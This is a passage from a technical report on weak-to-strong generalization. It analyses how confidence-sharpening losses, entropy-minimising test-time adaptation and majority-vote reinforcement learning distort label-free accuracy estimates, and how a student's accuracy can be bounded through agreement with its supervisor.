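Another variant in the 2023 paper multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each class and rescales the products to make the target. On a yes-or-no task, this multiplies their odds. If the supervisor's odds are 2 to 1 and the student's are 4 to 1, the target is 8 to 1, and once the student reaches 8 to 1, the next target is 16 to 1. If a group of similar questions all have the same label, the student's confidence keeps rising towards 1. This variant improved results on two language tasks but did not match the main loss.

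### The confidence that the loss leads to

The following derivation is original to this report. It extends the earlier derivation for ordinary cross-entropy to the auxiliary confidence loss, and assumes that hardened predictions match the student's answers.

1. Take a group of questions that the student cannot tell apart, so it gives yes the same probability q on all of them. Let r be the average weak label for yes in the group.
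2. Suppose the student answers yes, so h = 1. The average target is (1 − α) × r + α.
3. Cross-entropy is lowest when q equals the average target, so q = α + (1 − α) × r.
4. If the student answers no, the same steps give its confidence in no, with the average weak label for no in place of r.

In both cases,

confidence = α + (1 − α) × (average weak probability of the student's answer)

With hard labels, the average weak probability of an answer is the share of labels in the group that match it.

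The student will keep answering yes only if this confidence is above 0.5. Under ordinary cross-entropy, α is 0 and r must be above 0.5, so the student always gives the supervisor's usual answer in the group. At α = 0.2, r only has to be above 0.375. At α = 0.5 or above, any r greater than 0 is enough, and the student can keep giving either answer. The answer it settles on depends on what it was answering when α became large.

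### Effects on the three estimates

Averaging the formula over all the target questions gives AC. For a student trained on hard labels,

AC = α + (1 − α) × G

At α = 0.75, AC cannot fall below 0.75. A student that answers at random and matches half of its labels has an accuracy of 0.5 and an AC of 0.875.

The copying student from earlier had a G of 0.905, and the correcting student had a G of 0.755. The example below assumes that the confidence loss changes their confidence but none of their answers.

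| | Accuracy | AC without the loss | AC at α = 0.5 | AC at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying student | 0.725 | 0.905 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Correcting student | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.939 |

AC still ranks the two students in the wrong order, but the difference between them shrinks from 15 points to less than 4. At α = 0.5, the correcting student's AC is almost exactly right, but this is a coincidence. Its AC was 12 points too low without the loss, and the loss adds 12 points.

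An evaluator who knows α can undo the sharpening:

(AC − α) / (1 − α) = G

For the copying student, (0.976 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.905. This is the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor, not its accuracy, and it is easier to find by counting matches. The calculation also magnifies errors. At α = 0.75, if the student's real AC is 2 points lower than the formula predicts, the result is 8 points too low. With soft labels, the calculation gives the average probability that the weak supervisor assigns to the student's answers, which is also not the student's accuracy.

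DoC relies on falls in confidence, which the confidence loss multiplies by 1 − α. At α = 0.75, a fall of 20 points becomes 5, so DoC's estimate of the change in accuracy also shrinks to a quarter. The regression version of DoC can adjust for this if the evaluator fits it on the sharpened student. Because confidence falls a quarter as much for the same drop in accuracy, the fitted slope is four times as steep and the estimate stays the same.

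ATC has a different problem. The formula gives higher confidence to answers that the supervisor favours than to answers on which the student overrules it, with the dividing line at 0.875 when α = 0.75. Students become better than their supervisors by overruling them correctly, so ATC may put many right answers below its threshold.

Suppose a student agrees with its supervisor on 90 of 100 reference questions and disagrees on 10. It gets 84 of the 90 right and 6 of the 10, for an accuracy of 90%. ATC's threshold then falls between the two groups, with the 90 agreements above it. On 100 harder target questions, the supervisor makes more mistakes, so the student disagrees with it on 30 and gets 26 of those right. It gets 62 of the other 70 right, for an accuracy of 88%. ATC counts only the 70 answers above the threshold, so it estimates an accuracy of 70%.

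This is the opposite of the error from copied mistakes, which put wrong answers above the threshold and made the ATC estimate too high. A student could have both problems at once, and an evaluator without true labels can't tell which is larger.

### How closely real students follow the formula

The formula describes a student that has reached the minimum of its loss, but real students train for much less time than that takes. Burns and colleagues trained their students on the language data for at most two epochs, and α was still rising for part of that time, so the students' confidence may not have been close to the formula's value.

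The two halves of the target are also not equally easy to learn, because a student can always predict its own answers but may struggle to predict its supervisor's mistakes. Larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer of these mistakes. Burns and colleagues found the same trend in cross-entropy, which measures how well the student's probabilities, not just its answers, fit the weak labels.

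EleutherAI compares pretraining to a Bayesian prior, the probabilities the student starts with before training on any weak labels. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules produced them. But the prior makes the truth much more likely than the rules of thumb, and a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough to change that.

This would explain how the confidence loss can improve accuracy. In the earlier example, the true answer to 100 questions is yes, but the supervisor answers no to the 30 with a double negative. To keep the classes balanced, suppose the training data also contain 100 questions whose true answer is no. At first the student answers yes to all 100 questions whose true answer is yes. Under ordinary cross-entropy, it eventually learns to copy the supervisor's errors on double negatives, so it is right on 70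 of those 100 questions, with a mean confidence close to 1.

Suppose α reaches 0.75 before the student has learned the pattern. When the student later begins to recognise double negatives, its target for yes on those questions is 0.75, so it keeps answering yes. It answers all 100 questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. The loss has made this student more accurate and less confident than it would otherwise be. If the student had learned the pattern first, the loss would have reinforced the wrong answers instead.

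The early-stopping results fit this explanation. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised the gap recovered by 15 percentage points without the confidence loss, but by only about 5 with it. Students trained with the loss had apparently learned fewer of their supervisor's errors by the end of training.

An evaluator can test the formula without true labels by running the earlier calibration check, except that the mean confidence in each bin should now equal α + (1 − α) × the share of answers that match the supervisor. For example, a student trained on hard labels with α = 0.75 should have a mean confidence of 0.95 in a bin where 80% of answers match, even though this would fail the original check.

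This check requires knowing α. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists later methods that adjust the balance between weak labels and the student's confidence during training, or use a Bayesian version of the confidence loss. If α varies from question to question, a single value will not undo the sharpening.

### Reverse cross-entropy and related losses

Other losses sharpen confidence without an explicit confidence term. Ordinary cross-entropy multiplies the supervisor's probabilities by the logs of the student's. Reverse cross-entropy swaps them:

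reverse cross-entropy = −q × log(w) − (1 − q) × log(1 − w)

For a fixed weak label, this loss is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. If w is above 0.5, the loss is lowest at q = 1, whether w is 0.51 or 0.99. A student that reached the minimum would have a confidence of 1 on every question and an AC of 1. Hard labels don't work with this loss because the log of 0 is infinite.

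Reverse KL divergence equals reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy, so its minimum is different and it discourages extreme confidence. On a single question, forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, a fact used in a proof in *Distilling What Matters* (2026). On a group of questions that the student cannot tell apart, their minima can differ. Forward KL, like ordinary cross-entropy, leads to the average of the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL leads to the average of their log-odds.

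The next table applies these losses to the perfect student from earlier. When the true answer is yes, 70% of the weak labels favour yes and 30% favour no, but the student always answers yes. We calculated the student's confidence by minimising each loss, first for a supervisor whose confidence is always 0.7 and then for one whose confidence is always 0.99.

| Loss | Supervisor at 0.7 | Supervisor at 0.99 |
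|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or forward KL | 0.580 | 0.696 |
| Reverse KL | 0.584 | 0.863 |
| Cross-entropy with entropy penalty, α = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.896 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy is 100% and agreement is 70% in every row, but AC ranges from 0.58 to 1. An evaluator who does not know the training loss cannot interpret the student's confidence.

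In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse losses on chat preferences. They argue that forward KL makes the student match all of the supervisor's probabilities, including unreliable ones, whereas reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers the supervisor is confident about. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. The advantage was smaller with Pythia models, where reverse losses did better in 7 of 12 settings. Reverse cross-entropy combined with the auxiliary confidence loss, at a weight of only 0.2, also did better than ordinary cross-entropy combined with that loss.

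Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, simulated an unsure supervisor by moving the labels towards 0.5 without changing which answer each label favoured. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly became less accurate, but those trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy helps accuracy because the favoured answer may be right even if the supervisor is unsure, but it is bad for AC because it discards the supervisor's uncertainty.

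Xu and colleagues then combined the two losses, using reverse cross-entropy on questions where the supervisor's confidence was low and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. This could also make ATC's estimate less accurate. If a student fully minimized the loss on each question, its confidence would be 1 for a label of 0.55 but 0.80 for a label of 0.80. The student would be most confident on the questions where its supervisor was least confident, and ATC would rank those answers highest.

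The table gives each method's average accuracy over six supervisor-student pairs, calculated from the published results. The symmetric loss is a weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy on every question.

| Loss | Harmlessness preferences | Helpfulness preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
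| Choice of loss by supervisor's confidence | 95.54% | 68.38% |
| Symmetric loss | 95.31% | 68.65% |

The averages differ by less than 1.5 percentage points on either dataset. Switching losses could change AC by far more than that, so a large rise in AC after a switch would be weak evidence that the student had improved.

### Whether lower entropy helps the student

Recent theory suggests that a more confident student may be more likely to outperform its supervisor. The starting point is a result that Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved for training with reverse KL:

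student's cross-entropy with the truth ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy with the truth − reverse KL between student and supervisor

Yao and colleagues proved a similar result independently. Both proofs require that some available student matches the truth, and that averaging the outputs of any two available students gives another available student. An evaluator can measure the last term without true labels. If the assumptions hold, this term guarantees a minimum improvement.

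However, the improvement is in cross-entropy, which does not translate directly into accuracy. When the perfect student trains with reverse KL under the supervisor at 0.7, its confidence is 0.584 and its cross-entropy is 0.538, compared with 0.611 for the supervisor. The difference of 0.073 equals the reverse KL between them, so the guarantee is as tight as possible. But the rise in accuracy from 70% to 100% cannot be inferred from that difference.

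Xu and colleagues removed both assumptions, at the cost of an extra error term, and rewrote the bound as

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − reverse cross-entropy between them + student's entropy + error term

They conclude that lowering the student's entropy favours weak-to-strong generalization, and cite the auxiliary confidence loss as an example. The bound alone does not establish this. Reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy is reverse KL, so the entropy term in the bound cancels the entropy contained in the reverse cross-entropy. Lowering the entropy tightens the bound only if the other terms don't change enough to offset it.

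Sharpening lowers cross-entropy only if the student was underconfident. Raising the perfect student's confidence from 0.58 to 0.95 cuts its cross-entropy from 0.54 to 0.05. For a student that is right 70% of the time, raising confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 increases cross-entropy from 0.61 to 0.93. Neither change affects accuracy. Accuracy improves only if the loss changes the student's answers during training, as the confidence loss did in the 2023 experiments.

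AC can be misleading about whether this has happened, because it can rise more when the confidence loss fails than when it works. Suppose a developer retrains the copying student, whose AC is 0.905, with the confidence loss at α = 0.75. If the loss works and produces the correcting student, accuracy rises by 15 points and AC rises to 0.939. If the loss changes none of the answers, accuracy stays the same but AC rises to 0.976.

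### The missing measurements

No one appears to have published calibration measurements for weakly supervised students trained with the auxiliary confidence loss or reverse cross-entropy. In their earlier study, Yao and colleagues measured the calibration error of students trained with forward KL, which has the same minimum as ordinary cross-entropy. The 2023 experiments and the later work on reverse losses compared students by accuracy. EleutherAI scored students only on how well they ranked questions whose answer is yes above questions whose answer is no, and uniform sharpening would not change that ranking.

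Anyone repeating the 2023 design could fill this gap by recording each student's mean confidence, accuracy and agreement with the supervisor, with and without the confidence loss. Under the formula, a student trained on hard labels with α at 0.75 will have a mean confidence of 0.75 + 0.25 × G. A large departure from this value would show that sharpening in real students follows some other rule. The methods surveyed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that adjust α during training would need the same measurements at several points in the run.

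## Evidence from models trained to be confident

The closest measurements come from other kinds of training that raise confidence. This training sometimes leaves the ranking of answers by confidence much the same, sometimes makes the ranking worse, and sometimes makes the model collapse, so that its answers hardly depend on the question. Each outcome affects the three estimators differently.

### Image classifiers that learn from their own predictions

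Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on the unlabelled images it has to classify, such as photographs obscured by snow. The best-known method, Tent, adjusts a few of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions on each batch of images in turn. Tent is like the auxiliary confidence loss without the weak labels, because the model learns only from its own predictions.

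On a yes-or-no question, let c be the model's confidence and m the log-odds of its answer. The slope of the entropy with respect to m is −m × c × (1 − c), which is negative whenever c is above 0.5. Minimizing entropy therefore raises confidence in whatever answer the model already gives, most strongly when confidence is about 0.82. The formula doesn't include the true answer, but accuracy can still change because the model uses the same parameters for every image, so training on clear images also affects its answers to unclear ones. However, the model can also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same answer with complete confidence.

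*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied all three estimators to adapted models. The table shows the results on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. The method in the second row serves as a control because it only updates the network's internal averages to suit the new images and does not reward confidence. ETA minimises entropy like Tent, but skips images that the model is unsure about or that resemble earlier ones. The last three columns give average errors in percentage points.

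| Adaptation | Accuracy | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 17.3 | 13.7 | 4.0 |
| Internal averages only | 31.0% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Tent | 43.4% | 12.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| ETA | 43.4% | 34.4 | 7.9 | 10.2 |

Tent and ETA reached the same accuracy, but AC's error was almost three times as large after ETA as after Tent. DoC was affected much less, as expected if confidence also rose on the reference images. Compared with the control, ATC's error was slightly lower after Tent and about 3 points higher after ETA.

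Entropy minimisation did not always harm AC. On CIFAR10-C, a set of corrupted photographs in ten classes, AC's error was 7.5 points in the control and 7.7 after Tent. Both were well below the 17.4 points without adaptation, probably because adaptation had roughly halved the number of wrong answers.

Calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports both for one network on ImageNet-C. Updating the internal averages gave an accuracy of 33.7% and an expected calibration error of 2.7 points. Tent gave 43.1% and 8.5 points, and EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for changing important parameters, gave 48.4% and 14.3 points. Choosing among these three by calibration would therefore select the least accurate. AC's error cannot exceed the calibration error, so AC was off by at most 14.3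 points on average for EATA. This is far below the 34.4 points for ETA in the table, so the damage seems to depend heavily on the network and the exact method.

After adaptation, confidence kept most of its limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) set a threshold that flags 95% of wrong answers and measured the share of right answers it also flags. That share was 67.5% without adaptation, 70.1% after Tent and 65.1% after EATA, even though Tent had raised accuracy by 13 points and EATA by 22.

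### When entropy keeps falling and accuracy collapses

Zhang and colleagues also tracked Tent's entropy and accuracy batch by batch. Entropy fell quickly, while accuracy rose briefly and then dropped until the model collapsed. Leaving out the images with the highest entropy didn't prevent the collapse.

In a longer test, the model adapted to 15 kinds of corruption in turn without a reset. With SAR, another method that minimises entropy, accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% for the first eight kinds. It then fell to 26.5% on the ninth and 0.1% on the tenth, where the original model scored 54.7%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that gave every image the same answer would score 0.1%. But collapse is hard to predict. Tan and colleagues ran SAR through the same 15 corruptions with a similar network, which scored 66.0% on the tenth.

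Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, measured how far such failures mislead AC. They ran six adaptation methods, either restarting for each corruption or continuing from one to the next, and compared temperature-scaled AC with an estimate of their own. Their method, AETTA, has two steps:

1. Switch off random parts of the network, ask for the answer again, and repeat ten times. The share of changed answers is a first estimate of the error rate.
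2. Average the class probabilities over the batch and compute the entropy of that average. Divide it by its maximum possible value, raise the result to the power of −3, and multiply the first estimate by it.

The second step raises the estimated error when a few classes dominate the model's answers. If the entropy is half its maximum, the multiplier is 8. The table gives average errors in percentage points over the six methods.

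| Dataset | AC, restarting | AETTA, restarting | AC, continuing | AETTA, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 6.4 | 5.1 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR100-C | 25.4 | 8.6 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 21.7 | 9.6 | 19.7 | 9.2 |

AC did worst under continuous adaptation on CIFAR100-C, where its estimates were off by 58.3 points with Tent and 76.6 with EATA. AETTA's were off by 5.9 and 4.2, respectively. The EATA model's accuracy must have been about 6% or less, because another estimator in the study was off by 94 points, so AC must have estimated that accuracy at around 80%.

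AETTA's second step can overestimate a weakly supervised student's error because it treats an uneven mix of predicted answers as a sign of failure. If 80% of the true answers are yes and the student's average prediction reflects this, the step multiplies its estimate of the student's error by 2.7 even though nothing has gone wrong.

Accuracy on labelled reference images can reveal a collapse, but it is a poor guide to how much harder the target questions are. Lee and colleagues also used the adapted model's accuracy on held-out, uncorrupted images to estimate its accuracy on corrupted ones. In the same CIFAR100-C test, this estimate was off by only 11.0 points for Tent and 1.7 for EATA, because the two collapsed models did badly on uncorrupted images too. For the four methods that didn't collapse, it was off by 17 to 46 points.

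Choosing settings by confidence can select a collapsed model. Kim and colleagues adapted models to Camelyon17, a yes-or-no task of spotting tumours in tissue images, using different learning rates. The most confident model, the one with the lowest entropy, was 48 percentage points less accurate than the best, so its accuracy was at most 52%. The model with the highest accuracy on labelled reference images was only about 1 point less accurate than the best.

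### Language models rewarded for confidence or consensus

Since 2025, researchers have used similar ideas to train language models that write out their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct. Without true labels, a developer can instead reward the model's confidence or reward answers that match the majority of its own attempts. The model then supplies its own labels, whereas a weakly supervised student also gets labels from another model.

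Rewarding low entropy and rewarding agreement with the majority vote can both improve accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only to reduce entropy improved reasoning. In *CoRE* (2026), majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

Majority-vote training also raises a model's confidence when the majority answer is wrong. GRPO, a common training algorithm, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward for that question and divides by the standard deviation. If a share v of the answers match the majority, those answers score √((1 − v)/v) and the rest score −√(v/(1 − v)). At v = 0.5 the scores are 1 and −1, but at v = 0.9 they are 0.33 and −3. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as the majority approaches 100%. *Consistent Paths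 Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the favoured answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

This can raise both accuracy and overconfidence, as an invented example shows. On 60 of 100 questions, the model's most common answer is right, and the model gives it 70% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the model gives it 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time.

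| | Accuracy of a single attempt | Average share matching the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| After full convergence | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who used the majority share to estimate accuracy, a method much like AC, would report a gain of 34 points when the real gain was 6. More samples per question wouldn't fix this, because they only help when the majority is wrong by chance in a small sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these cases from those where the majority is wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong.

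He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several confidence and consensus rewards and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of this collapse depended mainly on the starting model, in particular on whether its confidence matched its correctness. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial majority-vote answers were wrong.

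In the example, accuracy never falls, because each question converges to its own majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to interactions between questions, since training on one also changes the answers to others. In the worst case, the model ends up giving every question the same answer, and its self-assigned reward keeps rising as accuracy falls. Keeping the mix of answers balanced did not reliably prevent collapse in a neural network, because it could collapse in another way. A weakly supervised student could therefore answer yes and no equally often, as the confidence loss in the 2023 design encourages, while its answers have little to do with the questions.

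Researchers still disagree about when these rewards work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that it depends on whether errors across a batch push the model in a shared direction. Similarly, a student may ignore a supervisor's random errors but can learn its systematic ones.

Watching the votes during training can help. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the majority answer's share of the answers to each question and how often the majority answer changes. These two measures show whether the model is still undecided. Once the model has converged, though, the share is near 1 and the majority answer no longer changes, even if it is wrong.

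True labels don't prevent overconfidence either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when the reward is correctness alone, the best solution for a question puts all the probability on one correct response. This makes models more confident in general, including when they are wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that a reward for correctness doesn't penalise guessing. It improves calibration by also scoring the model's stated confidence, which requires true labels.

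### Fine-tuning that changes the ranking

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make confidence a worse guide to quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six language models on translation, question answering and school mathematics, and tested 12 confidence scores on each. The training data contained correct answers rather than weak labels. The researchers judged each score by discarding outputs from least to most confident and tracking the average quality of the rest. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

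After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). One extra epoch of training could lower the measure by as much as 0.29.

Token probabilities tended to rise whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, confidence rose but quality fell for 51% of test answers between the first epoch and the end of training. One explanation is that outputs similar to the training data become more probable regardless of their quality. A student that trains on a supervisor's systematic mistakes might become more confident in similar mistakes for the same reason.

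The researchers also fine-tuned models on questions about common misconceptions and measured how often each score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. This rate fell in 35 of 72 cases. For Qwen 2.5 14B with average token probability, it fell from 69% to 55%, slightly better than chance.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration error tended to rise when two language models reviewed and revised their own answers over several rounds. The study mostly used prompting rather than training, so it is only loosely comparable to training a model to be confident. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction improved one model's accuracy and calibration but worsened the other's.

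### Students that exaggerate their teacher's confidence

A student can become overconfident even when its training doesn't reward confidence. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) trained students on their teachers' soft labels with ordinary cross-entropy in more than 20 image and language settings. They compared the probability that each student and its teacher gave to the teacher's answer.

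In most of the language settings, students were more confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers were confident. In the image settings, students were less confident than their teachers where the teachers were unsure. This happened even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so the students had the capacity to match their teachers exactly.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, which learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. They prove for linear regression that distillation increases this bias. Suppose a teacher has learned 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one when its training stops. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs for the same time learns 99% of what the teacher learned of the strong pattern and 50% of what it learned of the weak one, so it ends up with about 98% of the strong pattern and 25% of the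 weak one.

This exaggeration can improve accuracy when the weak patterns are mostly noise. When the researchers mislabelled some training images, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels and the student had even less, and the student was about 3% more accurate. But exaggeration can also accompany a loss of accuracy, as on ImageNet. In a controlled test, a student improved on a teacher that had fitted all its training labels but did worse than a teacher that had fitted only half. A weak supervisor also makes many errors, although a student with extensive pretraining may have other ways to correct them.

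These experiments used the same kind of loss and labels as the language tasks in the 2023 design. The main differences are that the students were no stronger than their teachers and trained on the same examples as their teachers. If weakly supervised students exaggerate in the same way, their AC can exceed their supervisor's mean confidence, the ceiling derived earlier for students that fit their soft labels. An AC above that ceiling would then indicate exaggeration rather than higher accuracy.

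### What each outcome does to the estimates

If the ranking breaks down completely, DoC and ATC can no longer detect that the target questions are harder. This follows from the earlier formula for ATC's error, in an original derivation:

1. Let A₀ be accuracy on the reference set, A accuracy on the target set, and α the share of wrong answers that reach the threshold. If right and wrong answers are each as confident on the target set as on the reference set, then ATC − A = α × (A₀ − A) / A₀.
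2. The threshold lets through a share A₀ of all the reference answers. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, it lets through the same share of the wrong ones, so α = A₀.
3. Substituting gives ATC − A = A₀ − A, so ATC = A₀.
4. Mean confidence is also the same on both sets, so DoC = A₀.

In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, ATC's estimate would be 90% instead of 80%.

After a collapse, DoC and ATC can still estimate accuracy roughly correctly. Suppose a student predicts yes on every example with confidence near 1, and half the true answers in both the reference and target sets are yes. AC is near 1, but DoC is about 0.5, because accuracy on the reference set is 0.5 and the student's confidence is about the same on both sets. ATC gives the same result if the evaluator can break ties between confidences. But if only 20% of the true answers in the target set are yes,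 both estimates are about 30 points too high.

The table assumes that the evaluator measures the reference set again after training.

| Outcome | AC | DoC | ATC | What an evaluator sees without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises, ranking survives | Rises even if accuracy does not | Moves towards reference accuracy | Unchanged if the ranking is exactly the same | Higher confidence |
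| Ranking breaks down | Can be too high or too low | Returns reference accuracy | Returns reference accuracy | Possibly nothing unusual |
| Collapse | Close to 1 | Detects it if the reference set is similar | Detects it if the reference set is similar and there are no ties | Often one dominant answer, and lower agreement with the supervisor |

The evaluator can check how often the student agrees with its supervisor, which isn't possible in test-time adaptation. On yes-or-no questions, by the earlier identity, the student's accuracy differs from its agreement rate by at most the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is 90% accurate and agreement falls to 50%, the student's accuracy must be between 40% and 60%, however confident it is. If the supervisor is only 70% accurate, the range is 20% to 80%, so the same fall could mean either that the student has collapsed or that it has learned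 to correct most of its supervisor's mistakes.

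## Correcting confidence without true labels

An evaluator without true labels may know roughly how accurate the supervisor is, perhaps from the supervisor's record on other questions. This estimate and the agreement rate G together bound the student's accuracy. The bounds are often wide, so researchers have also tried to correct a model's confidence by comparing it with a better-calibrated model's confidence. The two obvious candidates for the better-calibrated model are the supervisor and the student's pretrained version.

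### The range that agreement allows

The following derivation for yes-or-no questions is original. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy and x the share of questions that the student and supervisor both get wrong.

1. They agree on a share G of the questions and are both wrong on x, so they are both right on G − x.
2. The supervisor is wrong on 1 − s. The student is wrong too on x of these, so it alone is right on 1 − s − x.
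3. Adding the two gives the student's accuracy: G + 1 − s − 2x.

Only x is unknown. It can't exceed 1 − s, the supervisor's error rate, and it can't be less than G − s, because the two models can't both be right more often than the supervisor is.

With a 70% accurate supervisor, the correcting student's agreement of 0.755 means x can be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.30, so the student's accuracy is between 0.455 and 0.945. The copying student's agreement is 0.905, so its accuracy is between 0.605 and 0.795. The true accuracies, 0.875 and 0.725, are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't tell which student is more accurate.

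When G is at least s, the range is s ± (1 − G), because the student changes the supervisor's answer on a share 1 − G of the questions, and each change either fixes an error or introduces one. This range includes the supervisor's own accuracy, s. Agreement can never show that a student is better than its supervisor, though it can show that the student is worse if G is far enough below s.

If the supervisor's accuracy is uncertain, the evaluator can combine the ranges for every plausible value. For the copying student, knowing only that the supervisor's accuracy is between 0.65 and 0.75 widens the range to between 0.555 and 0.845.

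Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible limits on the new test's error rates without assuming that the two tests make independent errors. In one application, a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the people with a positive laboratory result. If the laboratory test gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. It is 23.9% if the rapid test missed every infection that the laboratory test missed.

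Obradović narrows the limits further by assuming that when the older test is wrong, the new one is more likely than not to make the same mistake. For a student, this means that it copies at least half of the supervisor's errors, so its accuracy can't exceed G. This assumption would be wrong for the correcting student, because it would lower the top of the range to 0.755, below the true accuracy of 0.875. It doesn't narrow the range for the copying student, since an x of at least 0.205 already implies that the student copies at least 68% of the supervisor's errors.

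### Narrowing the range with the supervisor's confidence

If the supervisor is calibrated to the truth, the evaluator knows the supervisor's accuracy at each confidence level. The evaluator can then calculate a separate range for each level and average the ranges.

Suppose the supervisor has confidence 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. The table compares the correcting student with another student that has the same overall agreement, 0.755, but disagrees with the supervisor more often on the questions where the supervisor's confidence is 0.9.

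| | Agreement where supervisor has 0.9 | Range there | Agreement where supervisor has 0.5 | Range there | Overall range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting student | 0.885 | 0.785–0.985 | 0.625 | 0.125–0.875 | 0.455–0.930 |
| Other student | 0.700 | 0.600–0.800 | 0.810 | 0.310–0.690 | 0.455–0.745 |

Without the split, both ranges would be 0.455 to 0.945. The split lowers the top of the range by 20 points for the second student, because many of its changes must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. It barely narrows the range for the correcting student, which mostly disagrees with the supervisor where the supervisor's confidence is low, as a good student should. The bottom of the range would rise only if the student disagreed with most of the supervisor's answers at some level of confidence.

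The split must use the supervisor's confidence, not the student's. A calibrated supervisor is right on 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9, but on the questions where the student is confident, the supervisor's accuracy may be higher or lower than its own confidence.

Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, give a more general method for classifiers trained on weak labels, which also covers tasks with more classes and measures other than accuracy. They start with how the weak labels relate to the inputs, which they observe in the data, and how the weak labels relate to the true labels, which they estimate with a statistical model. They then compute the highest and lowest accuracy over all combinations of inputs, weak labels and true labels that fit both relationships. These bounds are only as reliable as the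 estimated relationship between weak and true labels.

They also explain that the range would narrow to a single figure if, among questions with the same weak label, the input gave no further clue to the true answer. They consider this unlikely in many situations, and it must be false when a student beats its supervisor, because the student improves by using such clues.

### Finding contradictions between two models

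Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use a weak but calibrated reference model to correct the probabilities of a stronger, badly calibrated model. They look for contradictions between the two.

In their example, two models predict whether an investment will double in value. The strong model gives a probability of 10% for half of the cases, group A, and 70% for the other half, group B. The reference always gives 50%. The method works as follows:

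1. Check whether any set of outcomes could make both models calibrated. If one could, the models are mutually calibrated. Here they are not, because the strong model's probabilities imply that 40% of the investments will double and the reference's imply 50%.
2. Assume that the reference is right, and find every pair of true rates for groups A and B that fits it. These pairs form the reference-compatible set. In the example they are the pairs that average 50%, such as 20% and 80%, or 60% and 40%.
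3. Replace the strong model's probabilities with the closest pair in the set. This step is called projection. The closest pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%.

The evaluator needs only unlabelled questions to learn these replacements, and can then apply them to the strong model's later answers without running the reference again.

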